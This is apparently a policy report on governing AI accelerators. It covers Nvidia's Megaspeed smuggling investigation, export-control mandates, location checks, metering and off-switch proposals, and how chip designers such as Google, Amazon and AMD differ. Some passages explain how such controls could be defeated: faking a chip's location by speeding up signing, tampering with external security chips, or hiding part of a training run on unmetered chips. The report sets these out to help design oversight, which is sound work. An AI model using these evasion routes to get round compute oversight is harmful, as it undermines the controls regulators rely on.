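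Nvidia lobbied more openly against the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have made chip designers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. It argued that its American customers weren't short of chips, and Congress left the measure out of that year's defence act. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy many Nvidia chips and also design their own, reportedly supported the bill. Their support wasn't enough, but it suggests that a government gains possible allies when large companies have different interests in the chip market. By November 2026 Nvidia was saying it had "always supported first and best access" for American and allied customers, a principle it could support while opposing the bill.

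Nvidia also has more to lose abroad than any other designer. Transformer attributes both its objection to backdoors and its unease about tracking to the worry that foreign customers will stop trusting its chips. A smaller designer might welcome a mandate that fell mainly on the market leader.

### Megaspeed and the limits of one company's records

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export-control violations. In June 2025, the month after the request for sales records, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American agents then visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, which is still open. Megaspeed denies the allegations. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its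 GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Dealing with one vendor seems to have worked well at first, since Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of investigators asking for records. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after Nvidia says it cut the company off. At the 2025 price of a Blackwell, $787 million would buy at most about 20,000 GPUs, and fewer if the sum includes the servers around them. A designer's block list applies to its own customers, but resellers and server builders have their own stock, and Nvidia may not know where it goes.

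Information also failed to reach Nvidia, which says that it never received a formal warning about Megaspeed. Such a warning usually comes as an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce tells a company that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, has ordered Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of all such letters since January 2025. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration didn't share its concerns with Nvidia. The earlier records request was a strong hint, though, and Nvidia acted on it. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) cites *New York Times* reporting,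 based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025. Commerce says it handled the case "strictly by the book".

On 1 December 2026, two House committees then questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in private for more than 11 hours to find out what the company knew. According to the Republican majority's summary, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, why it had stopped selling to it, or how much it had earned. Nvidia's sales department presumably knows the number of chips sold and the amount earned. The committees questioned the general counsel the next day, after which Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that the two men's accounts did not match.

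Huang's position changed over the same week. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares his written statements to the House and the Senate. On Tuesday he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By Thursday he was saying only that he had not believed it was doing so. He also dropped an assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export laws, and conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia-powered computers into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), though in 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He maintained at the hearing that Nvidia had followed the rules.

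A regulator that relied on Huang's public statements would therefore have been wrong about a basic fact for over a year. Commerce evidently didn't rely on them, because its investigation was already under way when he made that claim. Legislators, foreign governments and the public had no other source.

Having more designers would not have fixed this problem, because AMD's records couldn't have shown where Nvidia's chips went. But if one vendor had turned Megaspeed away while another kept selling to it, the difference would have given investigators a reason to ask questions. The better remedy is records that don't come from the seller, such as customs data, physical inspections, or the government register of exported chips that the Chip Security Act would allow. The committee seems to have concluded that it needs more than Nvidia's word. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony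 Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott asks whether American companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### One flaw, one crisis, one target

If an attacker found a way to extract keys from Nvidia's GPUs, or stole the key that signs their firmware, the damage would extend across most of the world's accelerators because the market is so concentrated.

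Suppose that every designer has a 5% chance each year of a break that defeats the checks on all its chips, and that these breaks are independent. The average loss is then 5% of coverage a year however the market is divided, but the division affects the chance of a large loss. With Nvidia at 64% of computing power and four others sharing the rest, there is a 5% chance each year of losing more than half of the coverage at once. If five designers had 20% each, three would have to fail in the same year, and there is about a 0.1% chance of that. In both markets, there is a 23% chance each year that at least one designer fails. With only one designer, that chance would be 5%, but a failure would remove all coverage.

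The 5% figure is invented, and a real attacker would put more effort into Nvidia's chips than into anyone else's because there are more of them to steal. Nvidia can also spend more on defence. If the flaw is in firmware, one patch from one company repairs most of the damage, which is a benefit of concentration. A flaw in the silicon or a leaked set of device keys cannot be fixed this way.

A company can also have a crisis unrelated to its chips. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was involved in espionage, and the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion when he resigned. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump and people in the technology industry urged it to, according to *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang’s return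 to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026). Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% on the news.

Nothing suggests that Nvidia's engineers stopped work on firmware during those 11 days, so the practical effect on chip security was probably small. The political effect may have been larger. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. A government that takes such an interest in who runs a company may hesitate to punish it. But the affair also hurt Nvidia in Congress, as a scandal at a small designer would hardly have done. On the day of the hearing, Scott endorsed the Chip Security Act for the first time.

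Foreign governments also know which company to question. In the summer of 2025 Chinese authorities raised concerns about the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently prompted in part by the American tracking bills. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that any such feature would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A location check needs neither, but a customer in Riyadh or Jakarta may not care about the distinction. If one company supplies most of the world's accelerators, one rumour can damage trust in most of them. Transformer notes the argument that this loss of trust would help Huawei, although Huawei's chips are still well behind in quality and quantity.

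### Did dominance or the investigation move Nvidia?

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the November programme was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The order of events gives some idea of the cause.

| Date | Pressure on Nvidia | What Nvidia did |
|---|---|---|
| May to June 2025 | Huizenga and Cotton introduce the Chip Security Act; Commerce asks for sales records on Megaspeed | Stops selling to Megaspeed |
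| July to August 2025 | China raises security concerns | Denies that its chips have backdoors or kill switches |
| Late 2025 | The bill remains before Congress | Introduces Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool |
| May 2026 | A House committee has passed the bill | Releases the tool generally |
| 10 to 17 November 2026 | Press reports on Megaspeed; Huang resigns; two departments confirm the investigation | Board creates a committee on export controls |
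| 24 to 30 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed; Huang is due before Congress | Requires the tool for neoclouds outside the United States |

Nvidia introduced the tool well before the public crisis in November, so the crisis can't explain why Nvidia built it. The tool has an ordinary commercial purpose, and Nvidia had the experience to build it from operating hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service. But Nvidia had known since May 2025, months before it introduced the tool, that Commerce was interested in Megaspeed, and the bill was also pending when the tool came out. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered.

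The decision to make the tool compulsory is easier to explain. Nvidia left it optional for about a year, then announced the requirement the day before Huang's House interview, along with a chief compliance officer, a new intelligence team and a direct line from the chief security officer to Huang. It had already built the software and could have imposed the requirement at any time, so the investigation is the obvious reason for the timing.

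New export rules also gave Nvidia a commercial reason for tracking, as a way of keeping sales open in South-East Asia. In November Commerce began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a base in Malaysia, worried about delays for honest customers but said that, if promising to use the tool would help get them approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

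AMD, Google and Amazon offer a rough comparison, since none of them was at the centre of a smuggling investigation. They don't appear to have announced anything like Fleet Intelligence's location check, or to have said much publicly about location verification.

AMD's silence is the most telling, because it sells accelerators to the same kinds of foreign buyers as Nvidia. IAPS judged that AMD's security modules could probably support location checks after a firmware update, so AMD seems able to act. Like Nvidia, it belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association and can let the association make its case. Google has had less reason to speak, since until recently its TPUs stayed in its own buildings. Its main connection with the subject is that researchers who demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 used Google's cloud servers, which any customer could rent, as landmarks. Amazon doesn't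 hand its Trainium chips to outsiders, and nobody seems to be smuggling them.

These cases are weak evidence because the three companies differ from Nvidia in several ways. They still count against the idea that designers will adopt location checks on their own once the technology is available. AMD probably has the technology and a similar business, but it hasn't had Nvidia's troubles and has done less on location checks.

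Nvidia's dominance still played a part. Smugglers want its chips because Chinese developers already know how to use them and because they are so common, so an investigation into chip smuggling was almost bound to reach Nvidia first. Its size also gave it the engineers to have a tool ready and enough power over neoclouds to impose one. But Nvidia had all of those advantages during the year when Fleet Intelligence was optional, and the tool covered about 1% of the company's chips.

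Nvidia can also still change the requirement. It could exempt an important customer or delay the start date, and no outsider could force it to explain. The Chip Security Act would remove some of that freedom if Commerce insisted on pings, but Commerce could instead accept audits. Nvidia would then still decide how far the tracking went, and Commerce could rely only on its inspectors to check the answers.

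## Does a mandate need to reach chips that cloud companies build for themselves?

Whether a mandate needs to reach captive chips, such as Amazon's Trainium, depends on its purpose. If it is only meant to stop smuggling, it can treat them lightly, because the owner can probably account for every one. If it is meant to check large training runs, it would miss some of the world's biggest clusters by leaving them out, since Anthropic uses Trainiums and TPUs for Claude, one of the leading families of AI models. The answer also depends on which chips are still captive, and that changed a good deal in the autumn of 2026.

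### Stopping smugglers

Smugglers can get Nvidia GPUs from resellers, and even a single server is useful by itself. A TPU in Google's own data centre is a poor substitute, because Google bought it to use and has no reason to pass it to a reseller. Google needs this expensive equipment, so it wants to prevent theft as much as the government does.

A thief would also have trouble using the chips. *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the two technologies that TPUs use to exchange data: ICI, which sends it over copper wires, and OCS, which uses tiny moving mirrors to steer beams of light from one set of servers to another. Google owns both the software stack and the architecture, according to Tom's Hardware. A thief could presumably get a few stolen TPUs to run, since Google publishes many of the tools that its cloud customers use to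 program them, but a cluster big enough to train a leading model would also need Google's links and switches.

A government can therefore rely mostly on stocktaking for captive chips. An inspector can compare Broadcom's delivery records with Google's inventory and visit a few sites, and neither step requires a key inside the chip.

### Checking training runs

A verifier cannot tell what a chip is computing from its location. If states agree to ban training runs above a certain size, as Barnett proposes, a verifier has to estimate how many operations a group of linked chips has carried out, perhaps by reading meters like those in the usage-licence proposals. It needs readings from nearly every large cluster, because a developer can hide a banned run on a single unmetered one.

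Developers have disclosed that some of those clusters consist of custom chips. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had signed up for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027, which "will power our frontier Claude models". Google has said that it trained several generations of its Gemini models on TPUs. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a blog post on Google's chip sales, OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead the optimisation of its most advanced models for TPUs, in both training and inference.

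Amazon's Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana, is the largest known Trainium deployment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it had about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 at the end of 2025, all for Anthropic. That is around 750,000 chips, or more than half of the 1.4 million Trainium2s Amazon has disclosed.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what a site like this can do:

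1. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training.
2. If a run achieves 40% of that speed, one H100-equivalent completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days.
3. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a size at which some laws already start to regulate a model, therefore needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents for three months.
4. Project Rainier, with 500,000, could finish the same run in about six days.

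The 40% is an assumption, and real runs vary, but even at 20%, training on Rainier would take less than two weeks. A mandate that exempted captive chips would not cover a site where Anthropic could train a model of that size several times a month.

### Who holds the installed chips

The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google owned the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total. Google's own chips, called TPUs, made up about 18% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, or about 3.6 million. Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google, so TPUs made up nearly three quarters of Google's computing power.

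The other four hyperscalers rely much more on merchant chips. TPUs and Trainiums together came to about 24% of the world's computing power, so the remaining 47 points of the five companies' 71% share must be chips from Nvidia and AMD. About two thirds of the computing power these companies own therefore came from outside designers.

These GPUs are nearly as easy to account for as a captive chip. Microsoft knows where its Nvidia GPUs are and wants to keep them as much as Google wants to keep its TPUs. The risk of smuggling therefore depends more on who owns a chip than on who designed it. China has about 10% of the world's computing power through legal sales and Huawei's production, and the five hyperscalers have 71%. That leaves roughly a fifth for everyone else, from xAI to small neoclouds in South-East Asia. Most of that fifth is Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. Its estimates don't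 account for smuggling, so some of those chips are presumably already in China.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains models. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power. Together with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, they are the five developers with the most computing power, and the five probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini. A verifier with a list of owners would know that Google has 3.6 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, but not which TPUs were training a model.

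### TPUs leave Google's buildings

Three announcements and reports in the last week of October 2026 made the TPU look much less like a captive chip.

Oracle and Google announced on 27 October that Oracle's cloud would offer TPUs (Oracle, 2026), the first time Google had agreed to supply them to another hyperscaler. Deployment of the 8t version for training and the 8i version for inference starts in 2027. Oracle will have custody of the chips because they go into its data centres, and according to reporting by The Information that Parekh relays, it is buying them outright. The TPUs will still use ICI and OCS to exchange data with each other, and will use Oracle's own network for everything else. Google is therefore supplying the links that would be hard for a thief to obtain, and Oracle's engineers will learn to run them.

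OpenAI's plan is less certain. The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* attributes it to one person familiar with the matter and gives no terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) describes it as part of an effort to add processing power quickly. A few days later, *L'idée discutable d'OpenAI d'acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, reported that OpenAI had half-confirmed the plan: data centres dedicated to its models would get TPUs. The job advertisement also suggests that OpenAI is serious, but nobody has announced whether OpenAI will own the chips or pay Oracle or another cloud company that does.

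Anthropic's commitments are the largest and the best documented. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the standard American registration document for a stock-market listing. Parekh reports that the form lists $161.2 billion in five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion in commitments to Google Cloud. Anthropic also estimates that it could spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Parekh puts the total at roughly $400 billion, about half of the company's total commitments.

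That total is a high estimate for TPUs, because the last item is an estimate of possible spending and Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs. Only the Broadcom leases are certain to be for TPUs. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended filing in early November raised the minimum owed to Google to $121.3 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the new total for all computing commitments as $895.4 billion. If the Broadcom leases haven't changed, TPUs account for 18% of that total if none of the Google Cloud money goes to them, and 32% if all of it does. Even the lower amount is more than all the AI revenue Broadcom expects in its 2027 financial year.

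Some of Anthropic's TPUs have an unusually complicated chain of custody, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces. For the first gigawatt or so:

- A company called AI XPV Platform, set up for this one transaction, borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys the racks and owns them.
- Anthropic leases the racks for five years.
- Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents the data centres and provides the space to Anthropic.
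- Developers such as TeraWulf build the data centres through separate companies, which own them.
- Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes another contract, in which Broadcom itself leases equipment to a subsidiary of Anthropic and accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of the quarterly fees. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that, as of 30 June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, while it spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Anthropic therefore uses these TPUs but owns almost none of them.

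The leases also weaken the assumption that nobody resells TPUs, because the racks are collateral for the investors' loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, which could put hundreds of thousands of TPUs on the market. The buyer would probably be another large American company, because few others could run them, but a government would want to know about the sale.

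The number of TPUs outside Google will soon be much larger. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's newest agreement covers about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from 2027. If those TPUs use as much power as the seventh generation, that is around 1.8 million chips, or 4.2 million H100-equivalents. All the TPUs sold through 2025 total 3.6 million H100-equivalents.

Google also sells TPU systems directly. Its parent company, Alphabet, said in its results for the third quarter of 2026 that these sales contributed meaningfully to cloud growth, but didn't give a figure. Hart's claim about direct sales therefore looks correct. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, spoke of strong demand "across a wide range of customers". If those customers come to include banks and smaller cloud companies abroad, Google will have the same problem tracking buyers that Nvidia has now.

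### Trainium, MTIA and Jalapeño

Anthropic, the largest outside user of Amazon's Trainium chips, rents them at Project Rainier and elsewhere, so Amazon keeps possession of the chips. In April 2026 Anthropic signed a larger agreement with Amazon, which aims to bring one gigawatt of Trainium into service during the year. According to its amended filing, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, though that can also pay for Nvidia GPUs and other services.

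Amazon could start selling Trainium chips to other companies, as Google did with TPUs. It has the same motive, since a customer with its own data centre may want the chips more than it wants Amazon's cloud. Epoch AI's ownership estimates wouldn't show these sales, because they assign every Trainium to Amazon.

Meta's MTIA is the clearest example of a captive chip, because Meta uses it for its own services. Meta makes far fewer custom chips than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI. For now, Meta matters more as a buyer and renter of other companies' chips, including capacity from Google, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave.

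OpenAI's new Jalapeño chip may never be captive in the way early TPUs were. Deutscher relays a CNBC report that Oracle intends to deploy the chip in its cloud. The two companies haven't made clear whether Oracle would hold the chips for OpenAI's own use or rent them to others.

### How many designers each purpose requires

The table groups the main chip families by who has custody of the chips and shows whether each purpose requires a feature that the designer must supply.

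| Chip family | Who has custody | Stopping smuggling | Checking large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, resellers and many others | Needed | Needed |
| TPUs in Google's data centres | Google | An inventory is enough | Needed |
| TPUs held by others | Operators of Anthropic's sites; Oracle from 2027; perhaps OpenAI | Needed once smaller or foreign companies hold them | Needed |
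| Trainium | Amazon | An inventory is enough | Needed |
| MTIA | Meta | An inventory is enough | Not yet |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI; Oracle later | An inventory is enough for now | Perhaps from 2027 |
| Huawei Ascend | Chinese companies | Not relevant to US export controls | Needed, but only China can require it |

For smuggling, the relevant designers are those that sell chips to outside buyers. Through September 2025, Nvidia had sold 10.7 million H100-equivalents and AMD 1.0 million, while Google and Amazon still kept almost all of their TPUs and Trainiums in-house. Nvidia had supplied about 91% of the computing power that non-Chinese designers sold to outsiders, so a mandate could cover 90% of that computing power by binding Nvidia alone.

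Google's outside sales raise that count to two. In the earlier scenario for the third quarter of 2027, in which custom chips do well, Nvidia has 43% of new computing power, Google 33% and AMD about 5%. If Google sells half of its TPUs to outsiders, Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the computing power sold to outsiders, and Nvidia and Google together supply about 92%.

A regulator should probably bind AMD too, although its share is small, because smugglers would turn to AMD's GPUs if those were the only good ones without a check. This makes three designers, or four if Intel sells enough accelerators to attract smugglers. The same four would have engineering work under the Chip Security Act if the Commerce Department accepted statements from American cloud companies. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would need to keep good inventories, but their chip designers would have no feature to build.

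Market share is a misleading target for a mandate meant to cover training runs. The four largest American designers supply 96% of installed computing power, but Huawei's 4% is about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for 18 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations if Chinese companies gathered the chips into large clusters. A better test is whether one operator could plausibly assemble 32,000 H100-equivalents of a given chip family.

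Nvidia, Google and Amazon pass easily. So does AMD, since Meta and Microsoft bought most of its Instinct GPUs in 2024 and may each have a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Huawei also passes. Cambricon had made only about 32,000 H100-equivalents in total by September 2025, so it would just reach the threshold if a single company had bought every chip. Meta's MTIAs might nominally total more than that, but most are too slow to be a good choice for training a large model.

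This gives five designers, four of them American. Meta and OpenAI could make it seven by the end of 2027, when each expects to have custom chips on the scale of a gigawatt. Jalapeño is an inference chip, but it matters for a limit on training because developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the good answers. Generating those attempts is inference, so a developer could run that part on Jalapeños and the rest on GPUs. A verifier that read only the GPUs' meters would then underestimate the size of the run.

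The same applies to any developer with several kinds of chip. Anthropic uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips and also rents a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI. If Nvidia's chips had meters and Amazon's Trainiums didn't, a developer in Anthropic's position could put an undeclared training run on the Trainiums. Missing one captive chip family could therefore weaken a training limit more than missing several small merchant designers would weaken export controls.

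### When a company vouches for itself

Cloud companies can object that a mandate is unnecessary for captive chips, because the operator can attest to what it has and what it does. The June wording of the Chip Security Act would let American companies do this for their chips abroad. The argument is reasonable for location, since Google would gain very little by lying about where its TPUs are, and Broadcom's shipping records would probably expose a large discrepancy.

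The argument is much weaker for training runs, because the company that signs the attestation is also the one with something to hide. If a treaty limited the size of runs and Google wanted to exceed the limit, its attestation would be reliable only if Google were honest, since it would be reporting on its own model, trained on its own chips in its own buildings.

Putting a feature in the chip doesn't solve this by itself. Google presumably controls the TPU's firmware, so it could choose what a meter on the chip reports. A regulator that bound Google as a designer would still have to trust Google's reports, even if they were cryptographically signed. An Nvidia GPU in Microsoft's data centre is different because Microsoft can't alter the signed firmware without Nvidia's key, and Nvidia has no particular reason to help Microsoft cheat.

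A mandate for captive chips would therefore have to involve someone other than the operator. An independent laboratory could examine the firmware and record its measurements, so a verifier could tell if Google later ran a different version. Broadcom could enrol each chip's public key as the chip leaves the production line, which would stop Google from leaving some chips off the list. Inspectors could check a site's electricity use against its declared chips. These measures all cost money and none is foolproof, but they don't depend on the operator's honesty.

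A company's statement can be more credible if lying carries a penalty. American securities law punishes false statements to investors, and outside auditors examine the accounts, so Anthropic's IPO filing is an example. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Outsiders learned this without any feature in a chip. But the filing gives spending over six months, so investors can't tell whether Anthropic did one enormous run or a thousand small ones. A company that stays private also needn't publish such figures.

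It also helps when one company runs the building and another runs the models, as Amazon and Anthropic do at Project Rainier, because Amazon could report how many chips Anthropic used and for how long. But Amazon isn't neutral, since both it and Google profit if Anthropic's models do well. Amazon invests in Anthropic, and the contracts filed with the S-1 cap its stake at 12%. Google has agreed to provide funding too, and can tie $30 billion of it to revenue targets.

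The lenders behind AI XPV Platform may be a better source of evidence. They release their money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and the racks are their security if Anthropic defaults. Presumably somebody checks that the racks exist before each payment. A regulator could ask for the records of those checks, which come from people who would lose money if the count were wrong. The records wouldn't show what Anthropic trained, but they would make it hard to hide a building full of TPUs.

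Selling TPUs to outsiders makes smuggling harder to prevent but training runs somewhat easier to check. When Oracle holds a TPU, Oracle can vouch for the chip's location and hours of use, Google signs the firmware, and a third company may train the model. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, which could partly reverse this division of roles. Anthropic would then control both the building and the training run, although Google would still sign the firmware on any TPUs inside. No outside company can vouch for the TPUs on which Google trains Gemini in its own data centres.

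## What does each additional designer add to the cost of a mandate?

Some of a mandate's costs stay the same however many companies design chips. Landmark servers can time replies from TPUs as easily as from GPUs, so the same servers, at a few million dollars a year, would work for every designer's chips. Other costs recur with each new chip design, and these determine whether a fifth or sixth designer is worth binding.

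### The work that starts again with each design

Even a location check, the mildest feature, requires a protected key in each chip, a factory record of the matching public key, and signed firmware that answers pings and rejects older versions of itself. Designers have to repeat all of this work for every architecture.

Each design also needs its own laboratory measurement of the shortest time in which the chip can sign, because signing time counts toward the ping's round trip. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the verifier's estimate of the distance grows by 500 km. A regulator could safely subtract only the shortest time that the chip could ever achieve. If it subtracted 5 milliseconds and a smuggler got the chip to sign in 3, the chip would look 200 km nearer than it was.

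Outside reviewers then have to look for flaws. O'Gara and colleagues note that today's security components were built mainly to protect a user's data from attackers, whereas under a mandate the user may be the attacker. A component with a good record in cloud computing therefore needs new tests. They also say that testing defences on high-performance AI chips may be difficult without the designer's help, so a reluctant designer can make the review of its chips slow and expensive.

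Finally, somebody has to run a verification service. NVIDIA issues new reference values with each build of its GPUs' start-up firmware, so a regulator running its own service would need a new set from each designer at every update. If a set arrived late, compliant chips would fail the check. Even a small error rate would add work. If a regulator checked 100,000 chips a day and one in a thousand failed by mistake, its staff would have to follow up 100 false alarms daily.

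One designer can release several chip designs. AMD launched two GPUs in its MI400 series, the MI455X for large AI data centres and the MI430X for government and scientific computing (AMD, 2026). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists four systems in the eighth TPU generation, the most Google has introduced in a year. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist, announced the last two, the 8tx and 8i Max, on 9 November 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*).

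Four systems may need fewer than four full reviews, though. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that the 8i Max puts two chips in one package and the 8tx replaces the Arm host processors with AMD ones. If the silicon and firmware are largely the same as in the earlier versions, much of the earlier review still applies. The new host would need checking, since it relays the pings.

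### What the four largest designers have already built

A mandate adds only the cost of work that a designer wouldn't have done anyway, and cloud customers with sensitive data already pay for some of the required work. NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin systems have security features that include hardware-level attestation, and NVIDIA names eleven cloud companies that are adopting those features, including CoreWeave, Lambda and Microsoft Azure.

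Nvidia has the most complete system, and its main gap is that Fleet Intelligence doesn't support attestation on Hoppers.

AMD says the MI400 series has secure boot, which rejects unauthorised firmware, and encrypted links between GPUs. AMD also advertises device-level attestation for Helios, the rack system built around the MI455X. These features are the right ones for a location check, but a regulator would still need AMD's reference values and some outside testing.

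Google's system for verifying its TPU servers is quite advanced, but Google does the checking itself. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how the company protects personal data processed on TPUs. Starting with Trillium, the sixth generation, Google extended its server security architecture to TPU hardware. Before two machines exchange data, each proves to the other that it is running approved software. The proof relies on Titan, a Google security chip with keys installed at the factory, and Google checks it against its own internal reference values. An outside auditor has reviewed the design, and Google plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence.

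Titan sits outside the main processor, which may matter now that TPUs are leaving Google's buildings. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, last updated in September 2024, warns that attackers can get around an external security chip by tampering with the slow connection between it and the rest of the machine. A smuggler might also move the TPU and leave the signing chip behind. Google addresses the tampering problem with Caliptra, a security block inside the processor. The document says Caliptra is for chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" but doesn't name a TPU generation that has it.

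Amazon builds its cloud servers, including those with Trainium, around Nitro, a set of separate chips that control the server's start-up, storage and networking. Nitro can help show that a server is genuine, but it doesn't establish whether each Trainium has its own key. If the Trainium chips do have their own keys, Amazon's extra work is mostly firmware and review; if they don't, a compulsory ping for individual chips has to wait for a new version of the chip.

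| Designer | Where the key is | Who checks the chip's report now | Main work left for a location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | In each GPU | Nvidia's service | Support for Hoppers; reference values for the regulator |
| AMD | Apparently in each GPU | Depends on the customer's system | Ping firmware, outside review |
| Google | In a separate Titan chip | Google's internal service | Tying the key to the TPU; outside access to the service |
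| Amazon | In Nitro, and possibly in each Trainium | Amazon | A key in each Trainium if it has none; ping firmware |

Nvidia and the others therefore differ mostly in who can verify their chips. Google and Amazon built their checks for machines that never left their own data centres, so neither needed a check that outsiders could run.

### What software can deliver, and what needs new silicon

Ansari sorts 20 governance mechanisms by readiness. Software-based location checks count as near-term, meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. A chip registry is also near-term, and a company can keep one without changing the chip. Metering, hardware off-switches and tamper-resistant location checks still require research and development.

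A cheap form of metering might be delivered as software. An H100 already counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic over its links to other chips, and a designer could base a usage licence on those counters. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined owner, because engineers added the counters for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. A custom chip may also count different things from a GPU, so a regulator would need a conversion for each architecture to add up one company's use of both.

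A stronger version puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure and passes all the chip's traffic through it. One enclosure is easier to harden than a whole chip, but breaking the enclosure defeats the entire scheme. Nobody has published how much the guard processor would slow the accelerator. The slowdown depends on how much data the chip exchanges with neighbouring chips, so a figure for an Nvidia GPU might be wrong for a TPU.

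Such hardware would need the 18 months to four years of development mentioned earlier, then up to four more years to spread. Four years seems long for the spread at present growth rates, since chips without the feature would fall to about 2% of computing power in that time if all designers started together and put it in every new chip. If a designer with 5% of new sales missed a year, 5% of that year's chips would permanently lack the feature.

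A regulator must therefore either wait for the slowest designer or accept different start dates. While it waits, designers keep selling chips without the required feature. Because the stock of such chips grows during development, O'Gara and colleagues favour mechanisms that designers can add to existing chips.

### The embedded off-switch as the demanding case

The hardened off-switch that Petrie proposed in 2025 takes far more work per design, even though its parts are small and standard. Each of the thousands of security blocks in a chip starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, which signs it. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance, and then subtracts one for every operation it lets through. It stops letting operations through when the allowance reaches zero.

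Designers could share the circuit for the block, but each would have to decide where to put it. Petrie suggests placing the blocks where signals have time to spare, so that they don't slow the chip down. Those places differ between architectures. A GPU has many processing units that work fairly independently, while a TPU passes data in a steady flow through a grid of thousands of arithmetic units.

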